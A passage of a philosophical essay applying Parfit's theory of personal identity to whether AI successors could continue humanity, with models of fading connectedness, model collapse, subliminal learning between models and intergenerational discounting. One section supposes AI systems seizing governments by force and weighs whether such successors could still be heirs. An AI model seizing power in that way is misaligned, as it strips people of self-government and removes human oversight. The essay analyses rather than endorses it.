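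Parfit replies that we should first ask why the brain matters. Nobody minds getting a new kidney if it works as well as the old one. If the brain is special, that must be because it carries our memories, intentions and character, and in the replica on Mars something else carries them. We can say that the replica is not Parfit, but on his reductionist view this means only that it is not physically continuous with him and that Relation R has an unusual cause. He thinks it cannot be rational to care much about either fact, though it may not be irrational to care a little, as someone might prefer their own wedding ring to an exact copy.

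The objection may still be right about identity. According to Eric Olson (2015), Parfit endorsed a formulation of his view in which a future person will be me if he is uniquely continuous with me and this continuity has its normal cause, enough of the same brain. This does not commit Parfit to thinking the normal cause is part of what matters.

Parfit then argues that the cause need not even be reliable. If the machine usually failed, it would be wise to take the spaceship, but a traveller for whom the machine worked would still have what matters, Relation R. Similarly, a patient completely cured by a treatment that rarely works is as well as she would be after a reliable one. Parfit concludes that any cause is enough.

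This reply is persuasive if we already accept that there is no further fact about who wakes up. Without that premise, the replica's being like Parfit in every way is little comfort, since the fear was that Parfit would not be there.

### Five routes from humans to their successors

Parfit stated the three versions for persons, so any verdicts about humanity are inferences from them. We first need to identify humanity's normal cause of continuity. The best candidate seems to be older people raising and teaching younger ones while both are alive. The table applies the three versions to this and to four other ways a later civilization could come to resemble ours.

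| Case | Narrow | Wide | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents teach their children | Continuity | Continuity | Continuity |
| A model learns from the human record | None | Continuity, in whatever training reliably passes on | Continuity, in whatever training passes on |
| A successor rebuilds human culture from archives, a thousand years after the last human | None | None, unless humans arranged a dependable revival | Continuity |
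| An alien culture matches ours by coincidence | None | None | None |
| A successor seizes power but keeps every human record | None | As for the model, if it lives by what it learned | As for the model, if it lives by what it learned |

The Narrow version counts only inheritance through upbringing, which seems even more parochial for humanity than for persons. For most of human history, people could learn only from people they met. Writing was once an abnormal cause, but nobody thinks that humanity began to die out when children started to learn from books by people who had died. Writing became a normal way to pass on what people think and value, and training AI systems might too.

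The model's place under the Wide version depends on what makes a process reliable. *The Diachronic Self* says that a person's continuity becomes less reliable each time it depends on somebody else's decision. Applied unchanged to humanity, this would count against ordinary upbringing, which depends on thousands of decisions by parents and teachers. But these decisions happen within humanity, much as signals between neurons happen within a brain. Developers who choose a model's training texts are also human beings deciding what to pass on, so their decisions don't count against the model either. The uneven results of training do count against it, because training passes on some kinds of link much better than others.

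The Wide and Widest versions have different implications in the case of the archive. Suppose that the last human dies in 2250, and that in 3250 machines from elsewhere find a vault containing our books, films, recordings and scientific data, including Ines's survey of the Aral Sea. They decide to live as the people in the records lived. They bring up their young to speak Portuguese and Uzbek, argue about our philosophy and take up our unfinished work.

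*The Diachronic Self* discusses a similar case, in which a group in 2330 that regards past deaths as a tragedy reconstructs the philosopher Francis Bacon, who died in 1626, by tracing causes back through time. The Wide version implies that Bacon ceased to exist and that someone exactly like him appeared later, because his return depended on what strangers happened to want. On the Widest version, which the chapter defends, Bacon himself returns after seven centuries, as though from a coma. The strangers recreated him because he had existed, and what he was like determined how they made him.

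One of Parfit's examples supports the chapter's view. A surgeon can replace a man's brain with exact copies of its parts in a hundred operations, replacing one part each time, or he can remove all the parts first and then insert all the copies. Either way, the man ends up with the same new parts connected in the same way, and only the order of the steps differs. It is hard to believe that he survives one procedure and not the other. Teaching children resembles the gradual procedure, since humanity replaces its members a few at a time. The archive resembles the second procedure, since every old part is gone before any new one arrives.

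The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon's copies are exact. When generations overlap, people learn many things from their elders that nobody would think to write down, such as how to calm a baby or when a joke has gone too far. The successors of 3250 would have to guess at much of this.

To inherit much from us, the machines of 3250 would also have to do more than understand our records. The last dated inscription in Egyptian hieroglyphs is from 394, and nobody could read the script again until Champollion deciphered it in the 1820s. Scholars then learned what ancient Egyptians had believed about the dead, but they did not start believing it. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) think that some small part of what made someone who she was can extend to another person if he sincerely adopts her beliefs and desires by learning them from her, directly or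 indirectly. If he studies her opinions and rejects them, she has merely influenced him. A book can carry such a link, and so could a chatbot without any experiences of its own. On this account, Egyptologists inherit very little from ancient Egypt, but the machines could inherit a great deal from us if they can believe and want things.

Under the Wide version, the verdict on the archive could also change if humans had built the vault with a machine to open it on schedule and raise a new generation. This would be closer to a teletransporter whose signal took a thousand years instead of three minutes. If Parfit is right about the cured patient, a lucky discovery would be worth as much afterwards as a planned one. The difference still matters to people deciding beforehand, because nobody who cares about human culture should rely on strangers finding a vault.

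### Why coincidence fails

Suppose that creatures a thousand light years away, who have never heard of us, have produced a civilization exactly like ours. They speak a language that sounds like Portuguese and have a play that matches *Hamlet* word for word. This is extremely unlikely, but possible.

On the Widest version there is still no continuity, because that version accepts any cause but requires that there be one. This requirement may look like a technicality, since the alien planet and the planet of the archive could be indistinguishable in 3250, and Parfit said that the effect is what matters. If he is right, why should it matter whether our *Hamlet* caused theirs?

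Parfit can answer that the effect he had in mind is Relation R itself, not just the later person's state. Nobody can remember an experience that had no influence on her, or carry out an intention that had no influence on what she did. A replica that a machine built from a scan of the traveller stands in Relation R to him, but one that formed by chance out of a cloud of gas would only resemble him.

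Some philosophers would reject this answer. Scott Campbell defends a theory like Parfit's that drops even the weakest causal requirement. Brueckner and Buford (2013) criticize his theory in *Against Psychological Sequentialism*. Daniel Kolak and Raymond Martin also think that survival needs no causal link. In one of their examples, discussed in the chapter *The Diachronic Self*, the universe flickers on and off every instant, and between instants a cosmic randomizing device generates endless possibilities and selects one that fits the instant before. They believe that if we discovered this, we would go on thinking of ourselves just as we do now. The chapter replies that on the most natural interpretation, the device chooses each instant because of the one before, so there is a causal link.

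In the other example in *The Diachronic Self*, all the stages of our lives are side effects of some hidden process, and none affects any other. The paper concludes that if this were true, there would be no persons. An intention could make no difference to what anyone later did, and we would have the same memories even if our experiences had been different, so nothing could count as responsibility or choice.

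For a similar reason, the alien civilization is no comfort to anyone who wants humanity to continue. The aliens would be just as they are if Ines had never surveyed the seabed, or if humans had never existed. Someone who thinks the world is better for containing plays like *Hamlet* has reason to be glad about the aliens, but would have the same reason if they had written a different play that was equally good.

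Suppose the aliens later find Ines's notes and finish her survey. *The Diachronic Self* considers a chance duplicate of Bacon who reads some of the original Bacon's writings and carries out an intention he finds there. It denies that this makes him Bacon, since the writings do not explain why he exists or why he is like Bacon. But on the generational reading, humanity's continuity consists of many separate links, and finishing the survey would be a real link. The aliens would have inherited one project from us, while their other similarities to us would still be coincidental.

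The simplest way to test for inheritance is to ask whether successors would have been different if we had been. This test can miss things that successors learned from us but could have discovered without us. Any creatures who count, even ones with no connection to us, will probably discover that there is no largest prime number, partly because it is true. AI systems that learned the theorem from us might have found it anyway, but they would still have got it from us, just as a girl can learn from her mother that fire burns even though she would soon have discovered it. Such links seem less important, though, than links to our languages, songs and unfinished plans, which nobody would have had without us.

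### How much continuity there is, and what it is worth

It is easy to confuse whether the route affects how much continuity there is with whether it affects how much that continuity is worth. *The Diachronic Self* shows why these questions differ for individuals. Suppose a woman will keep half of her present characteristics. She might gain nothing in place of the rest, gain about as many new ones, or gain so many that the old half becomes a small part of her. By the chapter's measure, the degree of connectedness is the same in all three futures, but nearly everyone would prefer some of them to others. *Persons in Prospect* similarly argues that our first-personal interest in future people may not come from their having the features of ourselves that we want to preserve.

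The archive mainly affects how much is inherited. Its successors lack whatever no record contained, but it is hard to see why a thousand years in a vault should make the beliefs they did recover worth less. Parfit's treatment of gaps suggests a less gloomy view than the objection that humanity had died in the meantime and nothing later could make up for that. He mentions a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. We can say either that the watch did not exist during that month or that it existed in pieces, and the owner is no worse off either way.

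A takeover is a harder case. Suppose that AI systems that have learned from the human record take control of the world's governments by force and preserve every document, recording and building. They might keep all this only as museum pieces, while believing and wanting quite different things from humans. The records would then do little for continuity.

But conquerors can also be sincere heirs. Rome had subdued mainland Greece by 146 BC, when its army destroyed Corinth. Educated Romans went on to learn Greek, study with Greek tutors, many of them slaves, and take up Greek philosophy as a guide to life. If AI successors treated our culture as the Romans treated that of the Greeks, many links would connect them to us, and under all three versions of the criterion they would be as continuous with us as if we had handed over power willingly. Each version is about how a belief got from one mind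 to another, which violence elsewhere need not affect.

If AI successors seize power, the continuity between humanity and them might be worth less, but there is also less of it. Most people intend that they and their children will go on having a say in how they are governed, and a seizure of power prevents that intention from being carried out, whatever else it preserves. The seizure also suggests that the successors did not fully take on the values by which we condemn such acts, although this is weaker evidence than it looks, since humans who hold these values often act against them.

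To judge whether the route itself matters, we have to compare equally admirable successors who inherited from us in different ways. One group inherited peacefully. The other descends, several generations later, from founders who took over by force, but it has given up domination, holds the values we would have hoped for, and regrets what its founders did. Parfit's example of the cure suggests that the two inheritances are equally good, and few people think less of the survival of Aristotle's works because Roman soldiers had a part in it.

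Parfit dismissed uniqueness as no part of a relation's intrinsic nature, but the cause of an inheritance is part of how the heirs are related to their predecessors. If a daughter has her father's farm because he left it to her, and a neighbour has an identical farm because he forced the owner to sign it over, we think their relations to the previous owners differ, even if both love the land. This does not prove that continuity by force is worth less, but it means that Parfit's principle about intrinsic nature cannot rule that out. To do so, he would have to rely on his comparison with artificial eyes. That comparison may fail, because eyes are valuable mainly for what they let us see, while handing something down may be valuable partly because somebody chose to do it.

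### Changes that people could ratify

Mogensen suggests an idea that would make the route matter directly. He describes a future in which no human organisms remain but billions of uploads exist, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many of us would think this very different from extinction as we usually imagine it. He says how we should define humanity depends on why we care about its survival. If we want to conserve a valuable thing that already exists, we will count future beings as human by how similar they are to us mentally and physically. But if we care instead about the quality of the values that govern the future, similarity to us is a poor test, because our own values are no doubt mistaken in various ways.

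On this second approach, Mogensen says, we might define future individuals as human if the transitions that lead from us to them, above all the changes in values, are ratifiable. To ratify a change is to approve it, often after the fact. Our descendants could then become very strange and still be human, as long as they became so "for the right reasons".

Requiring that the transition be ratifiable gives plausible verdicts about some of the five cases. Nothing leads from us to the aliens, so there is no transition to ratify. The takeover would be the clearest failure, even if the machines kept every record and shared most of our beliefs. The verdict on a trained model would depend on how its developers changed its values, which the causal versions of the criterion leave out. But Mogensen's sentence about ratifiability leaves open who would have to approve the changes, and when.

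The people who live before a change have the most to lose from it, and their approval would show that it developed from something they already valued. But requiring their approval would make moral progress very difficult. Most free citizens of ancient Athens would have refused to approve a world without slavery, and we do not think their refusal counts against such a world.

Approval by the people who live after a change is weak evidence that the change was acceptable, because the change itself can produce the approval. If a surgeon tampers with a man's brain to make him a devoted servant, the man will say he is glad of the operation. Successors who seized power could likewise secure later approval of the seizure by teaching their young to admire the founders.

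Perhaps each generation should ratify the changes that happen in its own lifetime, so that no one has to judge a distant future, as ancient Athenians would if asked about the twenty-first century. But a long series of small steps, each of which seemed reasonable to the people who took it, could lead to a world that everyone at the beginning would have found monstrous. Like strong connectedness, ratification can hold at every step without holding between the first generation and the last.

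The word "ratifiable" suggests another possibility, that nobody has to actually approve. What matters may be whether the earlier people *would* approve if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned well and were not afraid. This seems the most promising answer, but it needs a limit on what we let them learn. An Athenian who had lived for thirty years among people without slaves may well approve, but by then he would hardly be an Athenian of his time, and we would be asking the later people again.

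A better test might be whether those who wanted the change could have defended it with reasons that people already recognized before it happened. When British campaigners attacked the slave trade in the 1780s, they appealed to beliefs about God and human brotherhood that many of their opponents professed. Those opponents could have been persuaded without threats and without first changing their character, and some were.

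For AI successors, we would also need a way to find out what humans approve of, and humanity has no common decision procedure. Even with one, humanity's approval would not count for much if the successors had produced it by controlling what people read.

### Conquest and conversion

Human history contains many changes in values that fail these tests. Charlemagne fought the pagan Saxons for about thirty years. According to the Frankish annals, he had 4,500 of them executed at Verden in 782, and one of his laws from this period prescribed death for any Saxon who refused baptism. Within two generations, an unknown poet had retold the Gospels in Old Saxon verse, with Christ as a lord among his warriors. In 962 the pope crowned a Saxon king, Otto, as emperor.

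The Saxons of 770 would not have endorsed their forced conversion to Christianity, but most of their great-grandchildren, who grew up with the religion, would have. Under the causal versions of the criterion, the change was not unusual, since Saxon parents went on teaching their children and the Heliand poet put the new religion into an inherited form of verse. Even under the Narrow version, force does not count as abnormal, because conquerors have changed other people's religions, languages and laws for thousands of years.

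If humans must be linked to their ancestors only by ratifiable changes, most people alive today may not count as humanity's heirs, because nearly everyone has a conversion or conquest like this somewhere in their past. A defender of Mogensen's idea can avoid this absurd result by saying that Mogensen was defining which *future* individuals should count, starting from present people. But the defender must then explain why the future has to meet a standard that our own past did not. One could answer that we are entitled to want something better for our descendants than our ancestors got. I think that is true of people generally when they plan for their children, but it is a reason to value ratifiable changes more highly, not to say that other changes produce someone who isn't human.

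The Saxon case also shows that people can approve of the result of a change without approving of how it came about. One of Otto's bishops could have thanked God for his faith and still considered the killings at Verden a crime. Admirable successors could likewise ratify their values but condemn the AI takeover that led to them. Mogensen's proposal leaves open which of these judgments settles whether they count as human.

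Forced conversion among humans differs from a takeover without human survivors because the descendants of the conquered can judge the change for themselves. The children of the conquered Saxons helped to decide what Saxon Christianity would be like. Converted peoples have often kept old customs, changed the new religion to suit themselves, or abandoned it centuries later when they had the chance. If no humans were left after a takeover, only the successors could judge whether the change had been justified, and they would be judging their own case.

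## How connectedness fades over many generations

What successors inherit from us can fade over later generations, even if it was passed on in an admirable way. Each generation forgets some of what it learned and adds something of its own, so a civilization that begins as our heir may end up with nothing that came from us. This applies equally to human and artificial descendants. Philosophers have examined this kind of loss in the case of a single man who lives an extremely long life.

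### Methuselah

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis uses Methuselah, who lived for 969 years according to Genesis, to ask what happens to someone whose memories and character keep changing for centuries. At 150, Lewis's Methuselah has hardly any memories from before he was 20, and at 200 he has hardly any from before he was 70. His opinions and ambitions also change completely, and he learns not to make plans too far ahead because he will stop caring about them. Psychological continuity holds throughout his life, but by the time he dies he has almost no direct psychological connections to his young self.

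Lewis thought that connectedness was necessary for survival. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, quotes his definition of a person as a *maximal* collection of person-stages that are all connected to one another. A person-stage is roughly a person during a very short period, and a collection is maximal if it isn't part of a larger collection of the same kind. All the stages of an ordinary life form one such collection, but Methuselah's do not, because his stage at 20 has no connection with his stage at 800. Lewis supposed for the sake of argument that connections last 137 years. Every stretch of 137 years in Methuselah's life is then a different person, and at 400 his body belongs to a vast number of overlapping people.

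Lewis tried to bring this closer to common sense by counting person-stages instead of persons, so that Methuselah at 400 counts as one. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that this cannot save the view, and that the view has other absurd consequences. The standard psychological theory requires only continuity.

In a note to *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, his reply to Lewis, Parfit distinguishes two things people might mean by saying that Methuselah will be "a different person". They might mean that the same man will have changed a great deal, or that he will no longer exist and someone else will have taken his place. Parfit thought that weakening psychological connections support only the first claim, and that replacement would require a break in continuity. Methuselah is therefore one man all his life, but at 100 these connections give him little reason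 to look forward to being 900.

In 1971 Parfit had described everlasting beings with the same problem. They would have a reason to think of themselves as immortal, but little use for the word "I". If one of them said "I spent a year by the sea", nobody could assume that he remembered the year or shared any plans or traits with the person who spent it. Parfit suggested that such beings should talk about their earlier selves. They could use the term *ancestral self* for a self to which they no longer had any direct connection.

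On the generational reading, humanity is in Methuselah's position. On Lewis's view, every longest run of generations that were all connected to one another would be a separate humanity, and a new one would begin with each generation. On Parfit's view, there could be one humanity whose earliest and latest members have nothing in common except the chain of generations between them. Someone who predicts that the people of the year 12,000 "won't be humanity any more" may mean only that they will be very unlike us.

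### The levelling argument

Parfit's early view, that connectedness is the more important element in survival, leads to an argument about the distant future. Parfit did not make this argument, and it extends to generations something he said only about persons:

1. Connectedness is what matters most in humanity's continuity.
2. Over a long enough time, the connectedness between us and any successors, human or artificial, falls towards zero.
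3. So our remote human descendants and our remote AI successors will be equally unconnected to us.
4. So we have no more reason of this kind to care about the remote humans than about the remote AI successors.

This can be called the *levelling argument*, because it removes an advantage that most people assume human descendants have. It does not show that remote AI successors deserve our concern. It also does not affect reasons for concern that don't depend on connectedness, such as the fact that somebody will be happy or miserable.

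The claim that connectedness matters most is open to doubt even for persons, since Parfit later assumed that neither connectedness nor continuity matters more than the other. The claim needs still more defence for generations, because Parfit says in his reply to Lewis that, as things are, the R-relation never holds between different people. Anyone who uses the levelling argument must therefore believe that the thinner links between parents, pupils and readers also matter to some degree, and for the same reason as the links within one person's life.

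Parfit imagines creatures that divide, and their connections with their offspring weaken as the divisions go on. This gives the second premise some support. Psychological connections weaken as people forget, their plans succeed or fail, and their characters change.

### A model with invented figures

Suppose a human line keeps 80% of its links to us in each generation. Suppose also that an AI line keeps only 40% in the first generation, because much of what people are like does not survive training, and 95% in each later one, because machines are good at copying. After *n* generations, the human line has 0.8ⁿ of the original links and the AI line has 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates.

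| Generation | Human line | AI line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 38% |
| 3 | 51% | 36% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| 6 | 26% | 31% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 3.2% |

From the sixth generation onwards, the AI line is more closely connected to us than the human line, because one large loss can leave more connectedness than repeated moderate losses.

Both shares fall towards zero, as the second premise requires. The gap between them eventually shrinks, but the ratio grows, so that the AI line has more than twice as many of our links as the human line after ten generations and more than two thousand times as many after fifty. Someone whose concern was proportional to connectedness would by then care very little about either line, but far more about the AI line than the human one. Some other figures would give the human line the advantage.

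The levelling argument can still hold despite this if links are countable and eventually run out. Suppose each line starts with 4,000 links. The expected number left would fall below one by the 38th generation in the human line, after about a thousand years, and by the 145th in the AI line. After that, both lines would probably have none, and they would be equally unconnected to us.

### What the model leaves out

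The model counts generations, not years, so a line with fast replacement could lose nearly all its links even if it loses few at each step. If people have children at 28, the human line takes 280 years to reach its tenth generation and still has 11% of its links. If a new AI system replaces the old one every year, the AI line will have gone through 280 steps by then and kept about one link in four million. To match the human line after 280 years, it would have to keep about 99.5% of its links at every step after the first.

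The model also gives every link the same chance of disappearing in each generation. Suppose instead that a tenth of the human line's links are durable, and only 1% of these disappear in each generation. The rest disappear a little faster than before, so that the total loss in the first generation is still 20%. After ten generations, 16% of the links remain instead of 11%. After fifty, 6% remain, nearly all of them durable, compared with one in 70,000 in the simpler model. The loss we can observe over one lifetime is therefore a poor guide to the loss over a thousand years.

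Links also depend on one another. A community that gives up its language may also lose its proverbs, songs and jokes. In an extreme case, each generation has an 80% chance of keeping every link and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that destroys them all. The average share left after ten generations is still 11%, but that average combines an 11% chance that humanity has kept everything with an 89% chance that it has kept nothing. Someone who wanted humanity's culture to last would prepare differently for this than for gradual forgetting, perhaps by keeping copies in places that no single disaster could reach.

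Some connections skip generations. Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC, had few readers for several hundred years, until Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of his poem in 1417. Europeans then took up his ideas about atoms, which increased their connectedness with ancient Rome. A developer can likewise train each new AI system on the original human texts, so that losses do not accumulate from one system to the next.

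A few links may never disappear. No competent civilization would give up arithmetic, so if 3% of our links to the future consist of mathematics, both lines would level off at 3% instead of zero. Links to theorems that anyone could discover are among the less important, but arbitrary conventions can last a long time too. An hour has 60 minutes because Greek astronomers adopted the Babylonian habit of counting in sixties, which is about four thousand years old. It is hard to guess which of our own habits will last as long.

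### How fast people forget

The German Egyptologist Jan Assmann divided collective memory, the shared remembering that Halbwachs described, into two kinds that fade at different speeds. *Communicative memory* is what people tell one another about the recent past. It lasts eighty to a hundred years, or three or four generations, because it ends when everyone who heard the stories from witnesses has died. *Cultural memory* consists of texts, monuments and rituals, and institutions such as schools and temples can maintain it for thousands of years. Assmann also distinguished what a culture has merely stored, such as an old book in a library basement, from what people currently pay attention to.

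Attention to songs, films and scientific papers declines roughly as his division would suggest. It falls quickly while people are still talking about a work, and more slowly once they know it mainly from records. A simple model of this has three rates. Communicative memory disappears at a rate *p* and turns into cultural memory at a rate *r*, and cultural memory disappears at a much lower rate *q*. If a work begins with attention *N*, the attention it receives after *t* years is

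S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r·e^(−qt)]

The first term in the square brackets soon becomes negligible, while the second shrinks much more slowly. For example, if *p* is 0.25 a year, *r* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.005, a work loses 70% of its attention in ten years but still has 18% after a century. If attention fell at a constant percentage rate and lost the same 70% in the first ten years, only about five millionths of it would remain after a century.

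This curve generally fits the citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million American patents better than the simpler curves that earlier researchers proposed. It also fits the popularity of old songs on Spotify and of athletes' biographies on Wikipedia. The period in which people remember mainly by talking lasts about six years for songs and twenty to thirty for athletes.

Attention is an imperfect guide to connectedness. Engineers use Newton's laws every day without citing or thinking about him, but they are still connected to him. A work's share of attention also shrinks as new works appear, even if nobody forgets it. So these data probably exaggerate the loss of links. But they cover only a few decades, and as long as *q* is above zero, connectedness keeps falling toward zero in the slow phase. Two-speed forgetting therefore delays the levelling of the two lines but doesn't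 prevent it.

Linguists have tried to measure losses over much longer periods. In the 1950s Morris Swadesh proposed that every language keeps about 86% of a list of a hundred basic words, such as *hand* and *water*, over a thousand years. That is more than 99.5% per generation, compared with 80% in the model above. In 1962 Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt showed that the rate isn't constant. Icelandic and Norwegian both descend from Old Norse, but Icelandic has kept far more of its basic words. Iceland's isolation probably helped, and so did Icelanders' habit of reading the medieval sagas, which suggests that people have some control over how fast they lose their links with the past.

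### What models pass on to models

For an AI line, the losses after the first step depend on how each system learns from earlier ones. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, fine-tuned another on text the first had written, and so on for nine generations. By the end, a prompt about medieval masons produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation *model collapse*. Rare things disappear first, because each model writes too little about what was rare in its training text, and the next model then trains on even less of it.

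If the same thing happened to a line of AI successors, they would lose minority languages, local customs and unusual opinions long before they lost the multiplication table. The early losses would be among the links that most clearly come from us, so a count that treated all links alike would understate the damage.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues argued in the same year that collapse is avoidable if developers keep the human data. In the simplest mathematical case they studied, a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each model's output replaces all earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the error after *n* generations is the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. The original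 data still make up a shrinking fraction of each new model's training data, but they keep later models from drifting away.

Real training is far more complicated than fitting a line, and developers also filter and correct the text that models produce. Still, the result undermines the assumption that successive generations of AI must lose a fixed fraction of their links at every step. Whether they do depends largely on whether someone keeps the human record and continues to train on it. AI successors could avoid all loss by copying their weights exactly, but they would then learn nothing new and would hardly count as separate generations.

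Models can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on the lists, which contained no words. The copy had named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training, and it did so about 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this *subliminal learning*. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. The researchers also proved that, if two models start with the same weights, a small step of training on anything the first one writes will move the second one towards the first, or at least not away from it.

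This suggests that a family of closely related models could preserve dispositions very well and then lose many of them when developers started over with a new model. The loss would come in jumps instead of at a steady 5% per generation. Subliminal learning also shows that a model can be faithful to its predecessor without being faithful to us. The owl-loving model got its preference from an instruction in an experiment, and its students inherited it as readily as they might have inherited honesty. An AI line could pass on 95% of its character in each generation while that character had less and less to do with human beings.

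### Whether concern follows connectedness

The levelling argument assumes that if connectedness fades, our reasons for concern fade too. Psychologists have tested whether people's actual concern for their own futures fades in the same way. Bartels and Rips (2010) ran five studies, summarized in Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You*. In the first two, participants rated how psychologically connected they were to themselves at various times. The stronger they rated the connection between two parts of their lives, the less they discounted future benefits over that interval. This was true of money and of other benefits, such as good days at work.

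In the other three studies, participants read about characters who would go through a life-changing event, and they chose when those characters should receive benefits and costs. They preferred benefits before the change and costs after it. This is better evidence for a link between connectedness and concern than the ratings alone, because the researchers varied when the change happened.

Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, measured and manipulated people's sense of continuity with their future selves. When people felt less continuity, they were more willing to accept a smaller, sooner reward and less willing to wait to save money. Bryan and Hershfield (2012) found that appealing to people's responsibility towards their future selves increased saving more than appealing to their self-interest did, but only to the extent that they felt a strong "social" connection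 to those selves. People may thus be able to regard their later selves somewhat as they regard relatives.

People who feel less connected to their own futures do not necessarily care less overall. In a study of generosity and connectedness to the future self, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) found that people who expected to change more gave more to others. Parfit had hoped for something similar when he stopped believing that personal identity involves a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity.

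All these experiments concern changes within a single life, over years or decades, so they don't measure how people feel about the fortieth generation after them. They also describe what people do, which might be wrong. If we extended the pattern to humanity, we would want to enjoy the benefits before a handover to AI and leave the resulting burdens to our successors. Parfit suggested in a note that, within a single life, caring less about a weakly connected future might be morally questionable even if it is not irrational, since later selves have no say in earlier decisions. Remote successors are worse off in this respect, because an old man who resents what his younger self did can warn others, whereas nobody from the fortieth generation can warn us.

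### Partiality towards nearer generations

Economists who weigh the costs and benefits of policies such as cutting carbon emissions discount future welfare at a rate, δ, simply because it is later. If δ is 1% a year, the welfare of people a century from now counts for a little over a third as much as ours. Many philosophers think δ should be zero, since it seems unfair to count people for less because of when they are born.

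In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) considers a defence of discounting that appeals to partiality. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps a generation may care more about its children than about its remote descendants. He calls this *discounting for kinship*. In a talk, he traces the idea to economists, perhaps first to Kenneth Arrow. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of the economics of climate change, called it the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction".

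Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* that such a discount should level off at some point, because we owe some concern even to complete strangers. He also thought it should not apply to inflicting grave harms. Mogensen replies to these objections and then raises several limitations of his own. He argues that these limitations largely disappear when the decision belongs to the global community as a whole, as with climate change.

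If Parfit is right that the discount must stop before it reaches zero, the levelling argument has a milder conclusion than it seemed. Remote humans and remote AI successors would both be strangers whose interests still matter. Dumping nuclear waste where it would poison people in forty generations is wrong even if they have never heard of us. The same would apply to AI successors if they could be harmed.

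If kinship means biological descent, it separates human descendants from artificial ones, because only humans can have it. For any one person, it fades about as quickly as anything in the model. A woman passes on half of her genes to a child, but a descendant ten generations later gets, on average, only about a thousandth of their genes from her. This dilution does not occur for everyone alive now taken together. Apart from mutations and genetic engineering, all the genes of people in 2300 will come from people alive today. The global community could therefore base a decision on a biological kinship that barely weakens in three centuries. That kinship would be a poor reason for discounting those centuries, but remote human descendants would have it and AI successors would not.

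If kinship consists instead in having raised someone, or in shared customs and loyalties, then AI systems might be our kin to some extent. This kind of kinship is similar to the links in the model and would fade as they do, so appealing to partiality would not avoid the levelling argument.

### Whether an unbroken chain is worth something

One can resist the levelling argument by denying that connectedness matters most. Perhaps continuity has a value of its own, so that it matters to us whether the people of the distant future are linked to us by an unbroken chain, even if they have kept nothing of ours. At Cueva de las Manos in Patagonia, people stencilled their hands on the rock about nine thousand years ago. Few visitors could name a belief or a plan that came to them from those people, yet many find the hands moving. This is some evidence that our concern does not depend only on connectedness.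 But the visitors may be moved because the hands are just like theirs, and they might be as moved if they learned that the painters had left no descendants.

If continuity does matter, the invented figures lead to an odd result. The natural equivalent of Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness is half of the links between one ordinary generation and the next. Ordinary generations in the model keep 80%, so the threshold is 40%, which is exactly what the AI line keeps at its first step. If it had kept 39%, the AI line would never have been continuous with us, though by the sixth generation it would still have had more of our links than the human line. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on one percentage point. Parfit meant his threshold only as a rough one, and someone who values continuity between generations would do better to treat continuity as a matter of degree that depends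 on the strength of the weakest step.

Continuity may also connect too many people. Parfit imagines beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. After enough time, everyone who lived before a certain date may be an ancestral self of everyone who lives after some later date, so calling someone an ancestral self conveys very little. Human culture mixes similarly. A child learns from parents, teachers and books, and each of these has taught many others. Within some centuries, nearly everyone will be continuous with nearly everyone now alive who passed anything on. AI systems trained on the writings of millions of people become continuous with all of those people in one step. Continuity could then give us a reason to care about all of these successors, but not to care about some more than others.

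One compromise would be to care about both connectedness and continuity. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that treating both as reasons for concern can justify only a kind of discounting that other people can exploit. Suppose that half of our concern for a later generation depends on continuity and stays constant, while the other half depends on connectedness and falls by 20% in each generation. We must choose between giving 10 units of some benefit to one generation and 11 units to the next. If the earlier generation is our own, we will choose the 10, because our concern for the next generation is only 90% as strong, which makes its 11 units worth 9.9 to us. If the earlier generation is the tenth from now, we will choose the 11, because our concern hardly declines between the tenth generation and the eleventh. But once the tenth generation is alive, it will prefer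 the 10 for the same reason we did. Someone could charge us for a plan that favours the eleventh generation and later charge the tenth for cancelling it.

Concern would not reverse in this way if it followed only continuity, or only connectedness that faded at a constant rate. A defender of the compromise can reply that humanity is not a single person with one budget, and that each generation may simply disagree with its predecessors, as new governments do. But a series of generations that pays for plans and then pays to undo them will still be poorer than one that does neither.

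Even if the levelling argument succeeds, it doesn't apply to the near future. In the model, the human line has more links than the AI line for five generations, or about 140 years. That period covers the lives of everyone now alive and of nearly everyone they will ever meet. In the first generation, the human line has twice as many links, so a person who cared about connectedness would have a strong reason to prefer human children to artificial successors, whatever she thought about the distant future.

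The first step also affects how many links every later generation keeps. If better training raised the share that the AI line kept at the start from 40% to 60%, and later generations lost links at the same rate as before, each of them would have 50% more links. People alive today can influence that first step, but they can do little about how much the fortieth generation will forget.

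## Whether "would the successors be humanity?" must have an answer

Someone could know exactly how many psychological links each generation keeps and still ask whether the AI successors at the end of the chain are humanity. The answer seems to matter a great deal, since it would determine whether humanity has survived or died out. But if humanity's persistence consists only in more particular facts, a person who knew all those facts might have nothing left to find out.

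### The club and the Combined Spectrum

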